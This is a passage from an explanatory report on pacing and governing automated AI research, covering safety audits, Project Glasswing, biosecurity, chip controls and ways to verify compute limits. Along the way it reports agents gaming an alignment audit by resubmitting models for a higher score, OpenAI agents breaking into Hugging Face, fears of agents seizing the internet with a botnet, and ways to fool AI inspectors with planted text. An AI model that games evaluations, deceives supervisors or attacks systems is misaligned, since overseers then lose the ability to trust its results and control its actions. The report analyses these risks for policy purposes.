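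Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is more relevant to future systems than the tests on small models. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the two scores, and nobody checked whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning.

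Running the agents costs little. Most of the expense is in designing tests that people can trust, which is also where the approach is most likely to fail. In the August experiment, each attempt took about half an hour of training, so 150 attempts in a row would take about three days. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, the same number would take ten months. Companies could run some attempts in parallel, but they would need far more computing power. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capability, as in the threefold and fivefold case.

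Some dangerous faults may also have no test because nobody has seen them yet. An agent trying to deceive its supervisors could do much more damage than the agents in these experiments. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the August attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

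Automated safety research looks well worth funding for faults that people can already measure, but the results so far give much less reason to expect it to keep up with capabilities on faults they can't.

### Giving defenders access first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find and fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations in June, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

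Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month, the partners using the model found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repair has been much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table combines Anthropic's May update, figures that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's public dashboard that month, and the dashboard's November version (Anthropic, 2026).

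| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 | 532 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but for every flaw they fixed in between, AI found another 28 possible ones. Before a maintainer can fix a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. Nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

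Critics think Anthropic has also overstated the danger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time.

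The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed and confirmed only six, all of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the firms also count flaws that a maintainer would consider too unimportant to fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing enough detail.

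AI can help with the checking and repair too. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. They could move faster than open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code.

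SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now uses the stronger Mythos 5 to suggest repairs, but a person still has to approve each one before it is installed. This prevents a faulty repair from going straight into a bank's or hospital's systems, but it also limits how much AI can speed up the process. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), some of the credits will pay for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs seem more promising than fixing flaws one by one, because maintainers would not have to keep up with every new finding.

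The head start may also be too short. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds, and in 2025 companies took a median of 43 days to install critical fixes. That adds up to about eight weeks, even if defenders find and confirm the flaw on the first day. The US government's early access programme, which the Institute for Progress mentions alongside Glasswing, lasts only 30 days. Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying the published fix, so releasing fixes faster without installing them faster could make some users less safe.

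Competitors can also end the head start. Within a month of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI, which ran the test, had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and both models have since exceeded that trend (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

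Holding back a model also disadvantages everyone outside the programme. A hospital without access has to wait for its suppliers to fix their software, and researchers cannot use the model for harmless work. This seems reasonable for a few months if the fixes reach users in that time. If they do not, a longer head start would only increase the number of unfixed flaws.

### Preparing for biological attacks

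Attackers have more advantages in biology than in cyber security, and biology has no simple equivalent of finding and fixing a software flaw in advance. The Institute for Progress wants Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to invest in biological defences. The main options include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and keeping medical supplies ready.

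Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Developers can update screening software quickly, which matters because AI-redesigned proteins have already got past most commercial programs. But even if nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can use the tenth. Screening also takes staff time. If one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, staff would have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one.

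If an attacker gets past screening, early detection can limit the harm. For example, laboratories could regularly sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for unfamiliar sequences. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. AI could speed up the analysis, but someone has to pay for collecting samples even in years without an outbreak, and early detection helps little without the means to respond.

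Stockpiles are part of that response because governments can manufacture supplies before a threat appears. In the example at the start of this section, doing six months of the work in advance is enough for the safeguard to arrive on time. Good masks work against many airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones. Vaccines and drugs are more likely to fail against a pathogen designed to evade them, so governments also need spare factory capacity to make new ones. Chan and colleagues recommend public funding for better medical countermeasures because such preparations can take years. Stockpiled supplies expire and may never be needed, but many would also help in a natural pandemic.

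Stockpiles and early detection are worth having even if AI research never accelerates. They fail if the stored supplies don't work against a new pathogen and it spreads faster than factories can produce replacements. Faster AI research would do little to speed up that production.

### Keeping cautious developers ahead

Governments can also try to slow down rivals instead of their own companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an Institute for Progress report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time for managing risks and a stronger position in negotiations. The report calls for tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

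Suppose a cautious developer is ten months ahead of its rival at today's pace. It could spend those ten months on safety before the rival caught up. If the rival's research becomes five times as fast, the rival catches up in two months. Safety research at three times today's speed would get only six months' worth of work done in that time. If a shortage of chips holds the rival to 2.5 times today's speed, it needs four months to catch up, which leaves time for 12 months' worth of safety work if safety research still runs at three times today's speed.

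Chip controls could matter more as AI takes over research, because a company would need chips for its automated researchers as well as for training and experiments. But the evidence that the controls lengthen the lead over Chinese models is weak. On 70 cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models four to five months older, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. That lag has shrunk since 2025, though it might have shrunk more without the controls. The lag was longer on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will soon match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

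Chip controls cost chipmakers sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. They also fail if a rival can rent chips abroad or train its model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. The Institute for Progress therefore wants the government to track chip sales and help companies prevent distillation.

A thief who copied a model's weights could quickly erase a lead in AI, without the chips or months of research needed to train the model. As companies automate their research, Fist and colleagues expect weights to become more valuable to spies and to AI agents trying to improve themselves. They want intelligence agencies to help companies monitor their software, restrict access to information and mislead spies. The Institute for Progress also proposes testing security standards in a government facility.

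Strong security is slow and costly to build. It would not stop an employee from taking a good idea to a competitor, and it would not protect weights that a company publishes. Still, protecting weights looks like the better investment of the two, because stolen weights could help criminals as well as rival states.

The main objection to seeking a lead is that it can make rivalry worse. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may spend more on its own AI programme, relax safety rules, steal models or attack data centres. Chan and colleagues recommend international agreements and confidence-building measures to reduce the risk of conflict. Fist and colleagues expect a stronger position to help in negotiations, but this depends on whether the other side believes the United States would accept limits while ahead. The objection applies more strongly to chip controls than to weight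 security, because chip controls take away something a rival could otherwise buy.

A national lead also does not guarantee that anyone will use the extra time for safety. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was only about a month behind Anthropic in cyber attack capability, so even a long lead over China would not have let Anthropic hold back for long without falling behind another American company.

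## Proposals to limit the pace of automated research

Governments could also slow capabilities research to give safety research, defences and laws time to catch up. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both say they could support such pacing, but people use the word for very different policies.

### What pacing can mean

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as delaying when AI reaches a given capability level. The table compares four ways to do this.

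| Policy | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models for six months | Someone has to decide how and when to restart |
| Cap on capability gains | Models may improve only so much each year | A company learns how capable a model is only after training it |
| Conditions for continuing | No new training run until outside assessors accept the safeguards | Assessors may disagree about the risk |
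| Shift of resources | Companies move computing power and staff from capabilities to other work | Companies can mislabel what they are doing |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could enforce a pause in AI development by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for research. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, and see a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes under worse conditions, but wants governments to prepare ways to choose the speed of development.

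A cap on capability gains could, for example, bar any company from gaining more than 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The industry's best score has risen at about that rate since September 2024, so the cap would not affect the leading company unless research sped up. But it would have stopped Anthropic from catching up with OpenAI, because Anthropic's best score rose 15.6 points in a little over eight months.

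A waiting period is easier to apply. A company may train a new model but has to wait before using it to develop the next one, so older models do the research in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months. The wait would also delay when a new model could sabotage research or pass its own aims to a successor.

Some proposals set conditions for continuing, which let a company go as fast as its safeguards allow. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could require companies to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. This limit is looser than it may sound, because a risk of 1% every month adds up to about 11% over a year. It would also be very hard to tell whether a company was within the limit.

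### The Institute for Progress's proposal

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a version of pacing that combines thresholds with a shift of resources:

1. Specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks.
2. Set thresholds for those activities, based on careful analysis.
3. If a company crosses a threshold, give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from the risky activity.
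4. Direct those resources to AI safety, to society's defences, or to wider use of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers or building scientific tools.

CAISI would consult AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators, then draft guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and how to move resources without ruining the companies. The institute does not think that today's automation justifies moving resources, but it wants a plan ready before anyone needs it. Officials would consider a move if a threshold were crossed, but it would not happen automatically.

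The institute hopes clear thresholds will make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that research will ever speed up dramatically gives up little by accepting limits that apply only if it does. The institute leaves open which activities to restrict and whether the government should influence where the resources go.

Suppose a company has one million AI chips and the threshold is four times the 2024 pace of progress. When the company crosses the threshold, it reallocates its chips as shown below. The shares come from an illustration in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and do not add up to exactly one million because of rounding.

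| Use of chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Serving customers | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Safety and other research | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Capabilities research keeps about 30% of its chips. With the same amount of labour, it would run at about 58% of its previous speed (0.3^0.45) in Tadepalli's model, which gives experiment computing a weight of 0.45. If automated researchers did nearly all the work and also lost 70% of their chips, research would slow to about 30% of its previous speed. Progress would still be 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as in 2024. Moving human researchers to safety work would slow it further.

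The limit would also weaken as the company bought more chips. If its total grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did after the release of ChatGPT, 19% of the total would again come to 640,000 chips after about 11 months. The company would still have fewer chips for capabilities research than without the limit, but a regulator would have to keep reducing the share to hold research at the lower level.

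Leicht thinks limits of this kind are fairly easy to game. A company could label capabilities experiments as safety research, or train new models on the work it does for customers. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from research run on the computing power they set aside for safety, so a company that hid capabilities research there would be sharing it with its rivals.

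The Institute for Progress also proposes five criteria for near-term policies. They should:

- restrict only the work that could cause serious, irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

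The example does well on the second criterion, because 2.7 times as many chips serve customers after the shift. It does worse on the first, because it cuts all capabilities research, including work that may be harmless. It would fail the fourth if only the most careful company took part.

### Why companies do not slow down alone

Suppose two companies share a market worth 20, and each can either race or pace itself. They earn 10 each if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. An accident at one company can hurt the other, so AI accidents cost each company 2 if both pace themselves, 4 if one races, and 6 if both race.

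| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| A races | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Companies A and B each get 3 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 each. If both slowed down, they would get 8 each. The table leaves out harm to the public, which gives governments a further reason to step in. If the government fined each company 4 for racing, each would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

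Amodei hopes that reputation can have some of the same effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that these companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. In the table, a better reputation would have to be worth more than 3 to make a company slow down alone. It seems plausible that reputation could outweigh the burden of safety practices that require little sacrifice, but much less plausible that it could outweigh the loss of months of progress.

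A company that cares only about safety may also refuse to stop. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that a company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then look worse than continuing. But every company can believe it is the most careful one, in which case they all keep going.

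### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

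1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

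Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying that period's models to make AI safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

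On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the waiting period.

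Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

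One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the delay were fake. The security fixes could be useful in either case, but outsiders cannot tell how much capabilities work Anthropic gave up.

### How much time the delays could buy

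The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate what such measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic's delays and for the longer wait in Amodei's proposed law. Larsen and Dean made the estimate for a cap on computing.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
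| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

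The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic can still run experiments and improve its algorithms and data during the six weeks, and the new model will benefit from that work when training starts. The main loss is that the new model begins helping with research six weeks later.

A simpler calculation than the project's model illustrates the effect. Suppose the new AI model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. In six weeks without it, the company does work that would have taken 39.6 days with it (42 ÷ 1.06), so the delay sets research back 2.4 days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set it back 14 days. Delaying training could therefore gain much more time later, when each new model contributes more to research.

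The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a cap on computing slows research immediately, while a wait has more of its effect over the long term. They would ideally use both.

All these figures are rough. The model's results for the waiting periods are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement to a model, which would be unusually strict. Still, the difference between days and months is good reason to doubt that delaying a single training run slows progress much. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months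 apart. A six-week delay may be substantial for when a model reaches customers, even if it barely slows the company's research.

### Is pacing enough?

Some campaigners think that slowing down is not enough and want to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

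Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is far shorter.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate". He is therefore unconvinced that setting an example for other companies justifies racing to stay ahead of them.

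Much of this dispute depends on how long alignment will take. A domestic limit might provide most of the time needed if one or two extra years are enough, but if alignment takes ten years, it could at best allow time to negotiate something stronger. Larsen and Dean acknowledge this limitation in their own proposal. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more lasting agreement.

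### Lost benefits and competition with China

Slowing research could delay new cures, and even a short delay could lead to deaths. Amodei takes this objection seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The Institute for Progress replies that shifting resources could spread AI's benefits more widely. In the example with one million chips, customers get 320,000 more, and medical researchers could use some of them. This helps if scientists can find new treatments by using current models more, but not if they need a more capable model. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much good existing AI can still do.

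Opponents also fear that an American limit would let China catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, not its research lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both companies use the same share of their computing power for research, the American company could cut its research computing to 29% (1 ÷ 3.5) of its current level and still have as much as the Chinese company. The cut to 30% in the earlier example is nearly the same.

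That margin could disappear if China combined its resources. If five American companies split the country's computing power evenly and China put all of its own into one project, each American company would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. A cut to 30% would leave each company with about half as much as the Chinese project has. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to limit China's access to chips.

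Parrack adds that going too fast also has drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Time spent protecting models from theft might also preserve more of the American lead than it uses up. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to copy.

These replies make a moderate American slowdown seem acceptable as long as the United States keeps its advantage in computing. They are much less convincing for a slowdown lasting many years, so people who want one stress the importance of an agreement with China.

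### Collusion, favouritism and state power

An agreement to slow down could protect the public, but it could also spare the largest companies from having to compete. On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development at subscribers' expense (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

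A limit set by law would reduce this danger because rivals would not have to make a private deal. But it could still favour the companies already ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. For example, if companies could use only 15% of their chips for capabilities research, one with a million chips could use 150,000, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000. Exempting smaller companies would help them compete, but one of them might then be the next to build a dangerous model.

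Officials could also abuse the power to stop research, for instance by approving a political ally's model and blocking a critic's. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use, but under a clear administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees the government should have this power, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so undeveloped.

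Even if governments set no limits now, Leicht expects politicians to act once the speed of progress alarms them. If they have no careful plan, they may shut down a company or ban new models outright. A fixed limit on computing is a better starting point than an assessment of each model's risk because, although cruder, it gives officials fewer chances to favour some companies over others.

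## Verifying limits on automated research

If a government limits how many chips a company may use for capabilities research, someone has to verify that the company complies. Verification matters even more between rival countries, because a country that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats falls behind and still faces the danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to determine how such verification could work.

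### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors would track AI chips because frontier AI needs huge numbers of them and, unlike electricity, the chips have few other uses. Inspectors would first need to find every large computing site, including any that a company or country has hidden. They would then learn what each site runs and confirm that the declared work accounts for all its chips. Finally, they would check whether that work breaks the limit, for instance by examining a model's code, training data or test results.

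A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites. The government would then build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of getting caught.

### Why automated research is hard to recognise

A large training run is fairly conspicuous because thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, but automated research consists of many smaller jobs. An agent might spend an hour reading results and writing code, run an experiment on eight chips, and ask a second agent to check the outcome. Meanwhile, a customer's coding agent could be running on the same model in the same building. Reading the code might not be enough to distinguish the company's research from customers' work, because some customers train small models of their own and some of the company's agents write billing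 software.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller work would need more precise methods and could intrude on ordinary computers. Leaving it out is a serious limitation for automated research. At a company with a million chips, 1% of capacity is 10,000 chips, which is large by their definition, but the company could divide those chips among thousands of small experiments.

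Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A ban on training runs above a certain size is relatively simple to check because each violation is one big event. A waiting period before a company uses a new model for research is harder to check, because inspectors have to know which model each job uses and why. Enforcing a cap on capabilities research depends almost entirely on knowing the purpose of each experiment, since the same experiment can make a model safer or more capable. The Institute for Progress suggests that it may be impossible in principle to verify a rule that allows reinforcement learning only when it aims to improve alignment.

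### Four technical methods

The institute describes four kinds of technology that could let one side check another's computing without seeing its secrets.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering data centres | Power use and similar readings | The likely type of work, such as training or serving customers | Models, data and code |
| Secured functions in chips | The chip's own record of what it runs | A report that the work matches what the company declared | The code and model themselves |
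| Re-running a sample | Code, data and results for randomly chosen jobs | A match or a mismatch | All of it, if the re-run takes place on a sealed computer |
| Trusted AI inspectors | Internal files, code and logs | A minimal answer, such as "the company kept to the limit" | Everything else, if the inspector's memory is wiped |

Metering power use works because training produces large, coordinated peaks, whereas serving customers uses less power and uses it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that the two may be trivial to tell apart if nobody tries to disguise the work. A company could try to make training look like serving customers, or tamper with the meters. Disguise could slow the research, because chips doing dummy work to smooth out the peaks can't be used for research at the same time.

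Meters can also reveal undeclared work when a site uses more power than its declared jobs need, but only if the excess is larger than the margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 2% error could hide 2,000 chips running all the time. Research agents and customers' agents can use the same model in the same way, so their power use may look alike. The meters are simple, but nobody has shown that the analysis works against someone determined to cheat.

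Baker and colleagues also consider network taps, devices that intercept the data moving between chips. Taps would reveal much more than power readings do, and some could fit existing hardware. The strongest versions would require new equipment around the chips, and both sides would have to trust devices that handle extremely sensitive data.

Secured functions inside chips could eventually verify limits with the least error. Some chips on sale can already securely report limited facts about the code they run, through features such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing. Stronger versions could show which model a job used, which is necessary to verify a waiting period. However, each side would have to trust the chip's supplier. A hidden flaw could let the owner forge reports or let the maker spy on the owner, and some existing chips are too insecure to keep in use. This method is the closest to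 a commercial product, but rivals could not yet rely on it.

### Re-running a sample of jobs

Re-running works like a tax audit. The company keeps a log of its jobs, inspectors choose some at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats part of each one to see whether it gives the declared result. The chance of including at least one violation follows the same formula as for comprehension audits. If 1% of jobs break the rules, the chance of catching at least one is

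1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% with 100 checks

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3% with 500 checks

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many jobs the site runs, so the method suits very large sites. But the calculation assumes that every check of a violating job exposes the violation. The next table shows what happens if only half of those checks do, or if the company puts the forbidden work into fewer, bigger jobs.

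| Situation | Caught with 100 checks | Caught with 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of jobs break the rules | 63% | 99.3% |
| The same, but a check exposes only half of violations | 39% | 92% |
| The forbidden work fills 1% of computing time but only 0.01% of jobs | 1% | 5% |

Inspectors can avoid the problem in the last row by checking random hours of chip time instead of random jobs. The forbidden work would again make up 1% of the pool, and 500 checks would have a 99.3% chance of catching it.

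Sampling cannot catch a job that the company leaves out of the log, so inspectors would also need meters or chip records to show that the log is complete. Checks can raise false alarms too, because a language model can give slightly different outputs when it repeats the same job. If 1% of honest jobs failed to match, checking 500 of them would produce about five false alarms. Researchers have ideas for controlling this variation, but they still need tests for code designed to fool inspectors who re-run a job, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

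If re-running a job exactly reproduces the result the company declared, that proves only that the company ran the job it declared. The results would still match if the company had labeled a capabilities experiment "safety research".

### Trusted AI inspectors

An AI inspector could read an experiment's plan, code and results to judge the experiment's purpose. Both sides would first agree on a model and a question, such as whether capabilities research used less than 15% of the company's chips. The model would examine the company's files and give a short answer, and then its memory of the files would be erased. This method addresses the problem of purpose more directly than the other three.

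A company could fool an AI inspector by planting manipulative text in its files or by giving it only harmless ones. Whoever supplied the model could also have trained it to ignore certain violations. The Institute for Progress expects a constant contest between evasion and detection, and would never rely on an AI inspector alone. A fallible inspector could still help human auditors decide where to look within a company that cooperates, but it looks like the least dependable of the four methods for use between rival states.

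None of these methods was mature in 2026. Most of the promising ideas had no working prototype, and barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification, by a count the institute calls optimistic.

### Combining technology with people

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are chip functions, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Inspectors would combine the sensor readings with re-runs of declared work. The three layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, would cover every step from finding hidden sites to testing declared work, so a failure in one would not ruin the whole system.

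Several layers of verification can catch far more violations than one. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, three layers would catch 78% of violations and six would catch 95%. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, a project run by a few loyal people could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The verification layers that rely on people, such as whistleblowers and interviews, need little new technology, so they could start soonest. But automation may weaken them, because fewer people would know about a secret project if AI agents did most of the work. Countries therefore cannot count indefinitely on these layers to make up for immature verification technology.

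Verification also risks exposing trade secrets, holding back harmless research or giving too much power to whoever runs it. Some secured chips could block forbidden work, so whoever controlled them could shut down a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step, and limiting checks to large-scale computing. The second protection makes small research jobs harder to check, and it isn't clear how a government could fully check them while keeping that protection.

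### A consortium, test clusters and prizes

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would decide what needs checking and by when, fund technical teams and advise diplomats. Philanthropists could set one up without the government, but the institute thinks that rival companies would then be less likely to cooperate and that nobody would know which checks an international agreement might need. Foreign governments may distrust technology that the United States helped develop, but the institute accepts this because it thinks speed matters more. Ideally, it would let other governments at least observe the work.

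The first practical obstacle is the cost of hardware. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, so the consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to donate equipment. Researchers could then tamper with their own devices and try to break them.

Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems. One prize could go to a method that identifies a workload from power readings even when someone disguises it. Another could go to faster zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that can show, without revealing anything else, that a particular model produced an output. These proofs are far too slow for frontier AI. An earlier series of industry prizes paid out more than $4 million for work on such cryptography and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending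 on the category.

A larger contest would give each team a cluster using less than a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, such as a ban on pretraining, and could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This seems a good way to find weaknesses early, because arms control agreements need devices that work even when someone tries to cheat. But no contest can fully imitate a state's intelligence service, which might blackmail an employee or alter a chip before delivery.

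The institute would then have the consortium build a data centre where outsiders could verify all of the work, and ask intelligence agencies to attack it. Verification devices can give spies another way in, so the institute would keep this site separate from a data centre designed to protect model weights from the most capable attackers. It also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build complete prototypes. The institute's precedent is Project Vela, in which DARPA developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests.

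### Within one country

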